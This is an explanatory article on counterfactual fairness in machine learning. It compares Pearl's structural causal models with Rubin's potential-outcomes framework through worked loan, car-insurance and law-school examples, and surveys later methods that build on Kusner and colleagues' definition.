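# Counterfactual fairness in structural causal models and in potential outcomes: individual and group levels, and which notion implies which

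## Structural causal models and potential outcomes

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for automated predictions about people. A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, where a protected attribute such as race or sex defines the groups. A fairness definition specifies the sense in which a prediction should not depend on the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the criterion for the machine-learning systems that lenders, insurers, employers and police forces use.

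Checking whether a predictor is counterfactually fair requires a precise meaning for "would have been the same had." Two formal languages provide one: structural causal models, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and potential outcomes, usually associated with the statistician Donald Rubin. Kusner and colleagues wrote their definition in Pearl's language, but it can also be written in Rubin's. Writers on fairness often call Pearl's version individual-level and Rubin's group-level. Whether those labels fit depends on details of the two languages that are easy to miss when both use the same subscripts.

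Potential outcomes come from agricultural statistics. In *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, first published in Polish in 1923, Splawa-Neyman (1990) gave each plot of a field one unknown yield for each crop variety. The experimenter sees only the yield of the variety sown. Rubin extended the idea in 1974 from randomised experiments to non-randomised data, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, presented a simplified version called "Rubin's model". Structural models developed from the geneticist Sewall Wright's equations and path diagrams of the 1920s and from later work in economics. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, dates the modern form to the mid-1990s, when he combined those equations with graphs and potential outcomes.

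### A loan decision as a set of equations

A lender wants to forecast whether applicants will repay. Write A for the protected attribute, with groups 0 and 1; X for the features the lender sees, here a single credit score; Y for the outcome, repayment or default; and Ŷ for the lender's prediction of Y. When Ŷ = 1 the lender expects repayment and grants the loan. Suppose that these equations hold:

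- A = U_A
- X = 2A + U
- Ŷ = 1 if X is at least 4, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise

U_A and U are unobserved background variables. U_A represents whatever determines a person's group, and U represents everything else that goes into a score, such as thrift, luck and a steady job. A structural causal model is a set of equations like these, which determine each observed variable from its causes and from background variables. Kusner and colleagues write it as a triple (U, V, F), where V holds the observed variables and F holds one function for each of them. They also assume that no variable causes itself through a loop, so the values of the background variables determine the values of all the others. The list has no equation for Y because answering a question about Ŷ requires only the lender's rule and the equations for its inputs.

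Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and U takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often in both groups.

The equations get their causal meaning from a rule for changing them. To intervene on A, we replace the equation A = U_A with A = 1 (or A = 0) and leave the other equations and all the background variables unchanged. An applicant's score is then X_1 = 2 + U under A = 1 and X_0 = U under A = 0. Applying the lender's rule to these scores gives Ŷ_1 and Ŷ_0. Values computed this way are called structural counterfactuals.

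Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, use the term autonomy for the assumption that the other equations stay the same after the replacement. They warn that this assumption can fail. For example, giving a patient a drug may change how the patient behaves, and then the old equation for the patient's health no longer holds.

With A set by hand, applicants differ only in U, so four rows cover everybody:

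| U | X_0 | X_1 | Ŷ_0 | Ŷ_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

### The three steps of a structural counterfactual

The lender has turned down Mara, who belongs to group 0 and has a score of 3. Would she have got the loan if she had belonged to group 1? Pearl answers this kind of question in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

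1. Infer the background variables from the evidence. For Mara, 3 = 2·0 + U, so U = 3.
2. Replace the equation for A with A = 1.
3. Recompute everything else with the inferred U. Her score becomes 2·1 + 3 = 5, which is at least 4, so Ŷ_1 = 1.

Pearl's *The Mathematics of Causal Inference* describes the three steps for computing a counterfactual in terms of time. We first explain the past in light of the evidence, then change history just enough to make the supposition true, and finally predict the outcome from there.

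We infer U before setting A = 1 so that Mara's background stays fixed while her score can change. If we had set A = 1 first and then inferred U from her score of 3, we would have found U = 1, and the lender would still have refused. But that value of U describes a different person, someone in group 1 who reached a score of 3 with much less thrift or luck than Mara.

Evidence often doesn't determine U exactly. Suppose an auditor knows only that the lender refused an applicant from group 0. The refusal rules out U = 4 and leaves 1, 2 and 3 equally likely. Under A = 1 the lender would grant the loan for U = 2 and U = 3, so the probability that this applicant would have received the loan is 2/3. The steps are the same as for Mara, except that the auditor applies the equations to a distribution of U instead of a single value.

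An additive equation makes the calculation easy. Pearl shows that in a linear model with slope β, changing the cause from a to a' changes the effect by β(a' − a), whatever the values of the background terms. In nonlinear models, the answer can also depend on how the background variables are distributed. The modeler has to specify the functions and this distribution before the first step, and Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying the functions is "a strong assumption".

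### One value per person and per setting

The potential outcomes framework starts from the last two columns of the table and doesn't use the others. Each unit, here an applicant, has one value that the prediction would take under each setting of A, written Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1. The same notation applies to any variable that A might affect, so Y_1 is the repayment outcome under A = 1. No equation produces these values. Pearl describes them as primitive quantities in Rubin's framework and derived ones in his own. The two frameworks are equivalent in a formal sense, but their different starting points affect what an analyst has to assume.

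The link between these hypothetical values and the data is the consistency rule. If a person's actual attribute is a, then the actual prediction equals Ŷ_a. With two groups this reads

Ŷ = A·Ŷ_1 + (1 − A)·Ŷ_0.

The rule is a theorem in a structural model, since setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, but users of potential outcomes have to assume it. They usually also assume that a unit's outcome does not depend on other units' treatment. This would be false for a lender with a fixed budget, who can grant Mara's loan only by refusing somebody else's. Finally, they usually assume that "setting A to 1" has a single meaning. Wang and colleagues give obesity as the classic treatment for which this assumption fails. Race and sex raise the same concern, because setting A might mean ticking a different box on the form or living a different life from birth.

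Holland would have objected to the loan example at an even earlier step. In his account, a unit must be potentially exposable to each of the causes being compared, so a student's schooling can be a cause of a test result "whereas the student's race or gender cannot". The textbook chapter *Causality*, by Guido Imbens and Rubin, likewise ties causality to an action that someone applies to a unit. Pearl's formalism has no such restriction, since the equation for A can be replaced like any other. Anyone who writes Ŷ_1 for a member of group 0 has either set aside Holland's restriction or has in mind some manipulable stand-in for the attribute.

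Mara's file records Ŷ_0 = 0 but cannot also record Ŷ_1, because nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A structural model can calculate the missing value, but the result is only as good as the model's equations. Statisticians instead use averages. The average causal effect is E[Ŷ_1 − Ŷ_0], the mean difference over the whole population. In the table, the four differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 1/2, although no applicant has an effect of 1/2. Holland notes that when effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about.

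The conditional average effect, E[Ŷ_1 − Ŷ_0 | X = x], is the same mean among people who share the features x. It is 1 for applicants with a score of 2, who all have U = 2, and 0 for those with a score of 6, who all have U = 4. At a score of 3 it is 1/2, because the applicants with that score include both people like Mara and people from group 1 with U = 1.

Estimating an average effect from data requires an assumption about how people came to have their value of A. Ignorability is the assumption that the actual value of A is independent of the potential outcomes. It holds for our applicants, since U has the same distribution in both groups. The lender grants loans to 3/4 of group 1 and 1/4 of group 0, and the gap of 1/2 matches the average effect. Suppose instead that past advantage has sorted the same applicants, so that everyone whose U is 1 or 2 is in group 0 and everyone whose U is 3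 or 4 is in group 1. The table and the average effect are unchanged, but every application from group 1 now succeeds and every one from group 0 fails. The observed gap is therefore 1, and half of it comes from the sorting.

The usual repair is to compare like with like. In an example from Wang and colleagues, educated and motivated people are likelier both to join a job-training programme and to find work anyway, so the analyst compares participants with non-participants of similar education and motivation. Conditional ignorability is the assumption that, among people with the same X, the actual A is independent of the potential outcomes. It gives

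P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x) = P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | X = x, A = a).

Conditional ignorability justifies the first equals sign and consistency the second. The right-hand side contains only observable quantities, but it is defined only if positivity holds, meaning that both groups have a non-zero share of the people at every x that occurs. The loan example violates positivity because scores of 1 and 2 occur only in group 0 and scores of 5 and 6 only in group 1. The groups overlap only at 3 and 4.

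No data can confirm conditional ignorability, because checking it directly would require observing both potential outcomes for the same people. It is also hard to defend when A changes X, as in the loan equations. Pearl argues that people can judge whether one thing causes another, but hardly anyone can judge an ignorability statement by inspection, which seems right as a claim about psychology. However, a structural modeller has to assume a whole system of equations, while a user of potential outcomes needs only an independence assumption about one effect.

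### Observing, intervening, and asking about a case already observed

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three ascending levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. He holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

The sorted applicants show how far the answers can diverge. All three of the following questions concern loans and membership of group 1.

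- What share of the people who are in group 1 get a loan? All of them. This is observing, and the quantity is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- What share of all applicants would get a loan if everyone had A = 1? Three quarters, from the last column of the table. This is intervening, and the quantity is P(Ŷ_1 = 1), which Pearl also writes P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)).
- Of the group 0 applicants whom the lender refused, what share would have got a loan with A = 1? Their U is 1 or 2, and only U = 2 is enough, so one half. This is a counterfactual about cases already observed, P(Ŷ_1 = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = 0).

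People tend to confuse interventions with counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues borrow an example that shows the difference. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly call a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. As policies, calling heads and calling tails have the same expected payoff, so the interventional effect of the call is zero. But the counterfactual takes into account that you called heads and lost, and in that case calling tails would have won you $10,000.

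A version of the same slip matters for fairness because it affects what "given the person's features" means. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, notes that conditioning on X after an intervention generally differs from conditioning on the X a person actually had. Among the unsorted applicants whose actual score is 3, half are like Mara and would get the loan under A = 1, so P(Ŷ_1 = 1 | X = 3) = 1/2. Among those whose score would be 3 under A = 1, nobody would get the loan under A = 1, so P(Ŷ_1 = 1 | X_1 = 3) = 0. Pearl's do-notation expresses the second quantity, as P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1), X = 3). The first quantity is the relevant one for an applicant's complaint, because it combines the score the applicant actually had with the decision they would have received under A = 1.

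### Equal distributions and equal values

"The same prediction" is also ambiguous. Two random quantities are equal in law if they have the same probability distribution, so that P(Ŷ_0 = y) = P(Ŷ_1 = y) for every y. They are almost surely equal if they take the same value with probability one, P(Ŷ_0 = Ŷ_1) = 1. Almost-sure equality implies equality in law, but two quantities can be equal in law and still differ with probability one.

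A second hypothetical lender forecasts profit instead of repayment. Low scorers default, and high scorers pay off early and yield little interest, so this lender grants loans only at scores of 3 and 4. These scores belong to applicants with U = 3 or 4 under A = 0, and to those with U = 1 or 2 under A = 1. Half of all applicants get a loan under either setting, so Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 have the same distribution, but they differ for every applicant.

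How often Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 agree is a cross-world quantity because it depends on the joint distribution of each person's values under two settings of A. Nobody ever sees both values, so data on who got which decision do not reveal it directly. Splawa-Neyman faced this problem in his early work on potential outcomes. His formula for the precision of a comparison between two crop varieties contained the correlation between their yields on the same plot, which he had no direct way to calculate. He advised setting it to 1, accepting that this would often overstate the error. For the second lender, the correlation between Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 is −1. Ignorability does not solve the problem, because it links the distribution of each potential outcome to the data but does not determine their joint distribution.

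De Lara regards almost-sure comparison as "methodologically inessential" because analysts only work with samples from distributions. That is hard to dispute when the goal is to estimate a drug's average benefit. But an applicant who asks whether the lender would have treated her the same is asking about her own two values, and may not be satisfied to learn that the two values have the same distribution across applicants.

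Two older criteria use neither structural causal models nor potential outcomes. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group, P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1). Fairness through unawareness requires that the predictor not take A as an input. The first lender, who uses only the score, satisfies unawareness but fails parity, with approval rates of 1/4 and 3/4. The second lender satisfies both, even though every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

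## Counterfactual fairness in a structural causal model

Both lenders fail the criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed. It appears in their paper as Definition 5. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every combination X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a' = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a' that A can take.

Both sides condition on the person's actual x and a, and differ only in the subscript. On the left, Ŷ_a is the actual prediction, by the consistency rule. On the right, we set A to a' and let the change pass through the other equations. The probabilities reflect uncertainty about the person's background variables U, which x and a may not fully determine. Mara's x and a do determine her U, so her probability of getting the loan is 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

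The definition covers every y, so the whole distribution of predictions must match, not only its mean. It also covers every x and a, so a single failing profile makes a predictor unfair.

The original notation is Ŷ_{A←a}(U). Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, explains that the capital U marks a random variable and that the version above is equivalent. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, chose to show U because it points to the abduction step. The 2017 paper describes the definition as individual-level, but the definition's condition picks out everyone with the same actual A and X, so the comparison is at the profile level.

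If the predictor is a fixed function of X and A, the left side puts all its probability on one value, so the right side must put all its probability on the same value. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that, for such predictors, the definition is equivalent to a stricter version that requires almost-sure equality.

### Why the actual attribute stays in the condition

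We can condition on A = a while asking what would happen under a' because the condition describes what was observed, while the subscript denotes an intervention. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the conditioning as a way of extracting information about the individual's background variables. This requires A as well as the score, since a score of 3 implies a different U in each group.

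Silva adds a historical reason. The authors wanted to make it obvious that a fair predictor may use A, contrary to fairness through unawareness, and may also learn from features that A affects.

Conditioning on the score after the intervention, instead of the actual score, can even make a fair predictor look unfair. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example. If the loan equation is still X = 2A + U but the prediction is U itself, changing A changes nobody's prediction. But people who would score 3 under A = 1 have U = 1, while people who would score 3 under A = 0 have U = 3, so the two groups get different predictions.

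One could also add the decision to the evidence, as a textbook example by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell does. Kusner and colleagues accept this for explaining an existing decision process but not for building a new one, because a predictor that does not exist yet cannot provide evidence about U. The lender cannot use the true outcome Y either, because it does not know at the time of application whether Mara will repay.

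### Predictors built from what the attribute does not affect

A variable is a descendant of A if A affects it, directly or through other variables. In the loan model, X is a descendant of A and U is not. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A (Kusner and colleagues, Lemma 1), and this is the simplest way to satisfy the definition.

The proof is short. Let W stand for the non-descendants that the predictor uses, so that Ŷ = g(W).

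1. Setting A replaces the equation for A and leaves the others alone.
2. Neither A nor anything A affects appears in the equations that produce W. For any given value of U, those equations therefore return the same result in both worlds, W_a = W_a'.
3. It follows that g(W_a) = g(W_a') for every value of U, and so also under whatever distribution of U the evidence X = x, A = a leaves. The two sides of the definition are equal.

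Background variables count as non-descendants because no observed variable causes them. A constant prediction also satisfies counterfactual fairness, as does a coin toss. Silva accepts this and describes the criterion as a filter on information that sets no requirement for accuracy. The modeller still has to look for the most accurate predictor among those that satisfy it.

The lemma also allows a predictor to use the causes of A. A mother's race affects her child's race but is not affected by it, so a predictor could use it freely. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who finds this odd should protect the mother's race as well. Some later writers took that as a requirement of the definition. Silva says it never was one, and that choosing the protected attributes is a value judgement made before the mathematics.

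The converse of the lemma is false, because a fair predictor can use descendants of A. In a counterexample from Fawkes and Evans, the attribute adds 2 to X and the predictor depends only on whether X is even, which adding 2 doesn't change. In the loan model, Mara's 3 would become a 5, and both are odd. The predictor is therefore fair even though its only input is a descendant of A. The counterexample also refutes a remark in the supplement to the 2017 paper that, in a model of this shape, a predictor using X alone can be fair only if it is constant.

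A less contrived case comes from *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023), which proposes computing a person's features under every value of A and feeding them all into a symmetric function, which ignores their order, such as the average. Mara's actual score is 3 and her counterfactual score is 5, so the average is 4. Had she belonged to group 1, her actual score would be 5 and her counterfactual score 3, and the average would still be 4.

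In both cases the influence of A cancels, so the output is a function of U alone. X is even exactly when U is even, and the average score is always U + 1. A predictor can therefore use inputs that seem forbidden, as long as A has no influence on its output.

Such cancellation is rare. Fawkes and Evans consider models with discrete variables and predictors that take the features but not A as input. In almost all of these models, only functions of non-descendants of A are fair. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model with randomly chosen probabilities has probability zero of being one. If A affects every feature, this leaves only constant predictors.

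Giving the predictor access to A helps only if the model restricts which pairs (X_0, X_1) can occur. Suppose every pair occurs with positive probability. A person with score x in group 0 might then have had any score x' in group 1, so a fixed rule f(X, A) would have to satisfy f(x, 0) = f(x', 1) for all x and x', and only a constant does. The loan example allows a non-constant rule because its equations make X_1 exactly X_0 + 2 for everybody. That is a strong assumption about people, and the best-known example of counterfactual fairness depends on an equation of the same kind.

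### The red car

Kusner and colleagues use a car insurance example to show why deleting the protected attribute can make predictions less fair. An insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents.

Let A = 1 for members of that group, let U be aggressiveness, and let X measure how strongly a driver favours red cars. Suppose

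X = 2A + U and Y = 3U,

with U independent of A. Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 5. Abduction gives U = 5 − 2 = 3. If we set A = 0 and keep U, the driver's X falls to 3. Two insurers would treat this driver as follows.

| Predictor | Takes A as an input | Actual world (A = 1, X = 5) | Counterfactual world (A = 0, X = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(X − 2A) | yes | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5X | no | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The predictor that uses A is fair because subtracting 2A from X removes A's contribution and leaves 3U. The unaware predictor penalizes the driver for a preference in cars that is unrelated to aggressive driving.

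Neither formula needs a fairness expert to produce it. For any linear model X = αA + βU, Y = γU, Kusner and colleagues show that least-squares regression of Y on both X and A gives (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A. With the numbers above this is 3X − 6A, the fair predictor. Regression on X alone gives the slope βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U), where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. The slope is 1.5 when U has four times the variance of A. (A constant term would shift both predictions equally and leave the gap of 3 as it is.)

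Including A helps here because A has no effect on Y, but it does not always help. In another example, a city predicts arrests (Y) from where people live (X). Segregation makes neighbourhood depend on race (A), and police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily, so X affects Y. The outcome equation becomes Y = 3U + X. Regression on X and A then reproduces Y perfectly and predicts 14 for a person with A = 1 and X = 5, but 12 for the same person in the counterfactual world. The predictions differ because the regression includes a real effect of race on arrests, which a counterfactually fair predictor must exclude.

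So a perfectly accurate forecast can be unfair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of borrowers who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. Race is then a cause of default, and a lender who acted on perfect predictions of default would violate the definition. Kusner and colleagues consider this a merit, because the definition does not treat the historical outcome as the standard of fairness.

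The borrower still faces the higher risk, however, and a loan that ends in default may not help her. Silva acknowledges this and suggests that lenders could first screen out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, and that governments or charities could cover part of the cost of failure. This seems a fair answer, but it relies on institutions that the designer of a predictor usually doesn't control.

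### From a causal model to a predictor

The red-car calculation took the equations as given. In practice somebody has to propose them, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption.

- **Level 1** uses only observed variables that A does not affect. The modeller has to know which variables come after A in the causal order and needs no equations. When A is race or sex, few features qualify, and perhaps none.
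- **Level 2** adds unobserved causes, such as a student's knowledge, and a probability model that links them to the features. A person's x and a then give a distribution P(U | x, a) without fixing U exactly.
- **Level 3** adds equations that determine everything. If X = f(A) + U, for instance, the modeller can compute U as X − f(A). The red-car model belongs here.

Each higher level lets the prediction use more of the information in X but requires stronger assumptions about the model. The paper states that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that the untestable parts of a model are conjectures.

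Their algorithm, FairLearning, takes a causal model and a set of training records (a, x, y).

1. For each record, draw m values of U from P(U | x, a), by simulation if no formula is available.
2. Replace the record with m copies, each carrying one of the drawn values.
3. Fit a predictor g to the outcomes y by minimising an ordinary loss such as squared error. Its inputs are U and any features that A does not affect.
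4. For a new person, average g over P(U | x, a) and report the average.

The algorithm uses A and the features A affects only to infer U. It does not use a structural equation for Y because, as Loftus and colleagues explain, Y is unavailable at prediction time, and during training the predictor can be fitted directly to the recorded outcomes.

Step 4 has a gap because Lemma 1 covers g(U), while the reported average is a function of x and a. The two are the same when x and a determine U, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose U is 0 or 1 equally often in both groups. In group 0 the feature X equals U, while in group 1 everybody has X = 1. Let g(U) = U. A person in group 0 with X = 0 must have U = 0, so the algorithm reports 0. In group 1 the same person would have had X = 1, which gives no information about U, so the algorithm would report 1/2. The reported prediction therefore depends on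 A even though g(U) does not. The guarantee holds at Level 3, but at Level 2 it depends on how the model's uncertainty about U is spread over the groups.

In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) object that FairLearning is only a conceptual algorithm, because it requires the true structural model. They train a neural network to generate the features a person would have had under the other value of A, then penalise a predictor when its outputs for the real and generated features differ. This method doesn't require inferring U, but it still needs causal assumptions. Their consistency result for a single affected feature assumes that the feature always rises, or always falls, with its background variable.

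### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues first tried their approach on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average from entrance-exam score (LSAT), grade-point average (GPA) before law school, race and sex. They believed that race and sex influence both the LSAT score and the GPA, so Level 1 left them with no features.

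For Level 2, they assumed a hidden variable K, a student's knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. K, race and sex determine the expected GPA, LSAT score and first-year average. For Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex and kept the residuals, the part of each score that race and sex do not account for. They trained four predictors on 80% of the students and measured the root-mean-square error on the rest.

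| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

These errors were measured on real students who were not in the training data. The fair predictors had a higher error than the full predictor, by about 6% at Level 2 and 5% at Level 3. The comparison does not include a predictor that gives every student the same grade, so it is hard to tell how much of the predictable variation in grades the fair predictors still captured.

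To check fairness, the authors assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the survey and generated artificial students from it, once with their original race and sex and once with either race or sex changed. They then compared the full and unaware predictors' predictions for the two sets. Changing race clearly shifted the distribution of the full predictor's predictions and shifted the unaware predictor's less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had only a weak effect on the scores in the fitted model.

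The authors expected critics to object that a method will look good on data simulated under its own assumptions. They reply that researchers normally test causal methods on simulated data, and that a first study of a new concept should hold the assumptions fixed. After other researchers had applied the definition to models that might be wrong, Silva repeated that the fairness results rested on simulated data.

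The defence works for testing an algorithm, but a law school that wants to know whether its predictor is fair to its own applicants also needs a reason to believe in K. The check also compared distributions over many students, whereas the definition compares them profile by profile. A clear shift, like the one for race, does reveal unfairness. Overlapping curves are weaker evidence of fairness, since the lender reversed every applicant's decision and still kept the same approval rate. The small fitted effects support the finding about sex better than the curves do.

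### Recent methods that keep the definition

Researchers still build on Definition 5, and they often use the same law-school data. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) adjust the output of an existing predictor without retraining it. Their running example is a student whose coursework X depends on sex A, ability U and chance events, such as a distracting neighbour. They assume that U can be recovered from X and A. To form a counterfactual, they keep U fixed, set A to the chosen value and redraw the chance events.

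They redraw even when A keeps its actual value. The left side of the definition then no longer describes the prediction the student received, and the consistency rule no longer applies. Under this reading, Generali Lince and colleagues prove that a predictor is fair exactly when predictions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same U. This is easier to satisfy than the original reading for a fixed rule, because two draws for the same student may give different predictions without violating fairness.

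Their correction gives the same prediction to students who have the same ability and the same rank within their groups. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and consider students of one ability level. At the 80th percentile of predicted grades, a student in one group has a prediction of 3.0 and a student in the other has 3.4. The correction gives both the average, 3.2. Ability U is continuous, so in practice the method sorts students into intervals of U and ranks them within each interval.

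On the law-school data, the corrected predictor had 1.054 times the error of the uncorrected one, while a predictor that used only inferred knowledge had 1.086 times the error. By the paper's own measure, about 0.9% of the original unfairness remained in the corrected predictor, compared with 0.15% in the knowledge-only predictor. The correction method recovers some accuracy by using the coursework again, but is slightly less fair.

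Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, extend the definition from single predictions to prediction sets, which are ranges of outcomes that contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 90%. They condition on A = a and U = u instead of X = x, but they assume that X and A determine U, so the two conditions select the same people.

To decide whether a candidate grade belongs in a student's set, they measure its distance from the prediction twice, once with the student's actual race and features and once with the counterfactual ones. They keep the grade if the average of the two distances is below a threshold, which they choose on separate data. In the counterfactual world, the student would have the same two distances in the opposite order. The average is again a symmetric function, this time of distances instead of features, so the student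 would get the same set in either world.

With ordinary prediction sets on the law-school data, an average of 40.5% of the combined length of a student's actual and counterfactual ranges lay in only one of the two. The new method reduced this to zero but widened the average range from 2.85 to 3.11 grade units. The underlying point predictor remained just as unfair, so an admissions office that looked only at the middle of each original prediction would not benefit.

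Guldogan and colleagues also trained a predictor on U alone, which raised the mean squared error from 0.758 to 0.829. The square roots are 0.871 and 0.910, close to the 2017 figures for the full predictor and Fair Add, so fairness increases the error on these data by about the same amount under a different causal model. But the disparity is again zero only relative to a model fitted to the data. When they added random noise to U before computing the counterfactuals, the disparity rose only to about 3%. That test covers small errors in U, and an arrow missing from the causal graph could increase the disparity more.

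## Counterfactual fairness in potential outcomes

Definition 5 can be stated without U or structural equations. Silva writes it with potential outcomes alone, comparing the distributions of Ŷ_a and Ŷ_a' among people with the same x and a. For a predictor f(X, A), Ŷ_a' is f(X_a', a'), the rule applied to the features the person would have had if A had been a'. The analyst therefore has to start from the potential features X_a and X_a'.

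For the first lender's applicants, the possible pairs (X_0, X_1) are (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 6). Mara belongs to group 0 and scored 3, so her X_0 is 3 by the consistency rule. Only one pair begins with 3, so her X_1 is 5 and the lender would have granted the loan. Pearl's three steps gave the same answer using U.

If several pairs began with 3, the answer would be a distribution. Silva derives it under ignorability, which here means that A is independent of the pair:

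P(X_1 = x' | X = x, A = 0) = P(X_1 = x' | X_0 = x, A = 0) = P(X_1 = x' | X_0 = x).

Consistency gives the first equality and ignorability the second. The last expression is a cross-world quantity because it depends on how X_1 and X_0 are paired within each person. In the structural version, the equation X = 2A + U fixes the pairing, since the same U enters both scores and they always differ by 2. Silva warns that even experts can misread how much such an equation assumes. In potential outcomes, the analyst has to state the pairing explicitly, which makes its plausibility easier to judge.

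### Predictors built from potential features

Kusner and colleagues built fair predictors from the background variables U. The set of potential features {X_a, X_a'} works equally well, and Silva thinks it makes no conceptual difference whether one uses U or this set. A person's group determines which of the two scores, X_0 or X_1, the lender sees, but it changes neither score, so any function g(X_0, X_1) gives the same prediction in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

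Silva's example is a weighted sum, λ₁X_0 + λ₂X_1, with positive weights. With weights 1 and 2, Mara gets 3 + 2·5 = 13. If she had belonged to group 1, the lender would have seen the 5 and had to infer the 3, but the sum would still be 13. The function need not be symmetric, because each weight is attached to a fixed group, whichever group the person is in.

With this construction, the modeller also doesn't have to decide what U means or how many dimensions it has. Silva uses it to answer an objection that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic raised in 2022. They imagined a law-school applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. An applicant who still reaches an ordinary score is probably exceptional, but Fawkes and colleagues feared that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat the applicant as average.

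Silva replies with an example of two applicants who both score x, only the first of whom has the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's score, the first applicant would have scored at least x without it, and the second would have scored at most x with it. Both of the first applicant's potential scores are therefore at least as high as the second's, so any predictor that increases with both scores gives the first applicant at least as high a prediction. In the loan example, Mara's pair of potential scores is (3, 5), while an applicant from group 1 with the same score of 3 has the pair (1, 3).

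Silva's reply assumes a causal model in which the disability lowers scores. A model fitted only to applicants could miss that effect if the people with the disability who apply are mostly exceptional. Such selection was the main subject of the paper Silva was answering. The predictor also still requires the unobserved score. If x and a leave that score uncertain, averaging over its possible values can bring back the dependence on A that affects FairLearning at Level 2.

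### A label for a person and a random variable

Holland writes Ŷ_a(u) for the prediction that unit u would receive under A = a. His u is a label, like the number on an applicant's file, and his U is the list of all units. Pearl uses the same letters for background variables and their values. Silva points out that Pearl sometimes uses them in Holland's sense too, for example when Pearl, Glymour and Jewell write in their textbook that every assignment U = u corresponds "to a single member or 'unit' in a ...".

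The two meanings differ whenever two people share a background. Suppose 400 people apply to the lender, 100 with each value of U. Holland's list has 400 entries, one for each applicant, including Mara. Pearl's U takes only four values, and Mara shares the value 3 with 99 other people, some of them in group 1.

In Holland's setting, the population is typically a fixed list, such as the participants in a trial. Each unit's potential outcomes are fixed numbers, and all the randomness comes from who receives which treatment. Silva accepts this for auditing a finished batch of decisions, but it gives no way to make predictions about people outside the list. A lender needs predictions for next month's applicants, and the distribution of a random variable U covers them too.

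Silva suspects that Pearl's double usage led Plecko and Bareinboim, in their 2022 survey, to misread Definition 5. With a lower-case u, Ŷ_a(u) = Ŷ_a'(u) would compare two values for one unit, but the capital U in the definition means that distributions are being compared. The distinction matters less when U includes everything that can affect the prediction. People with the same U then have the same Ŷ_0 and the same Ŷ_1, so a statement about every value of U is also a statement about every person.

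### What the equivalence of the frameworks covers

Writers on fairness often mention in passing that structural causal models and potential outcomes are equivalent frameworks. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) does so before recommending each framework for different tasks. The claim rests on two results, one for translating structural causal models into potential outcomes and one for the reverse.

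Every structural model yields a potential-outcome model. The analyst computes the structural counterfactuals Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1, attaches them to A and X, and discards the equations. De Lara calls the result the entailed model and proves that it obeys consistency. The loan equations give Mara an individual effect, Ŷ_1 − Ŷ_0, of 1, so Makhlouf and colleagues seem mistaken when they write that structural models cannot easily express individual effects.

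In the other direction, Ibeling and Icard proved in 2024 that a structural model can represent any well-behaved potential-outcome model, and De Lara proves a variant for a single attribute, its covariates and an outcome. One can see why by treating each person's A, X, Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_1 as background variables and using the consistency rule as the equation for the prediction. Replacing A with 1 in this equation gives Ŷ_1, and replacing it with 0 gives Ŷ_0, so the structural model has the same potential outcomes as the original model.

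But A has no effect on X in this model, whereas in the original loan equations it adds two points to everyone's score. The lender satisfies Definition 5 in both models or in neither, because the definition involves only A, X and the potential predictions. However, the reason Mara was refused differs between the models. De Lara therefore warns that a structural representation may not describe the real causal dependencies.

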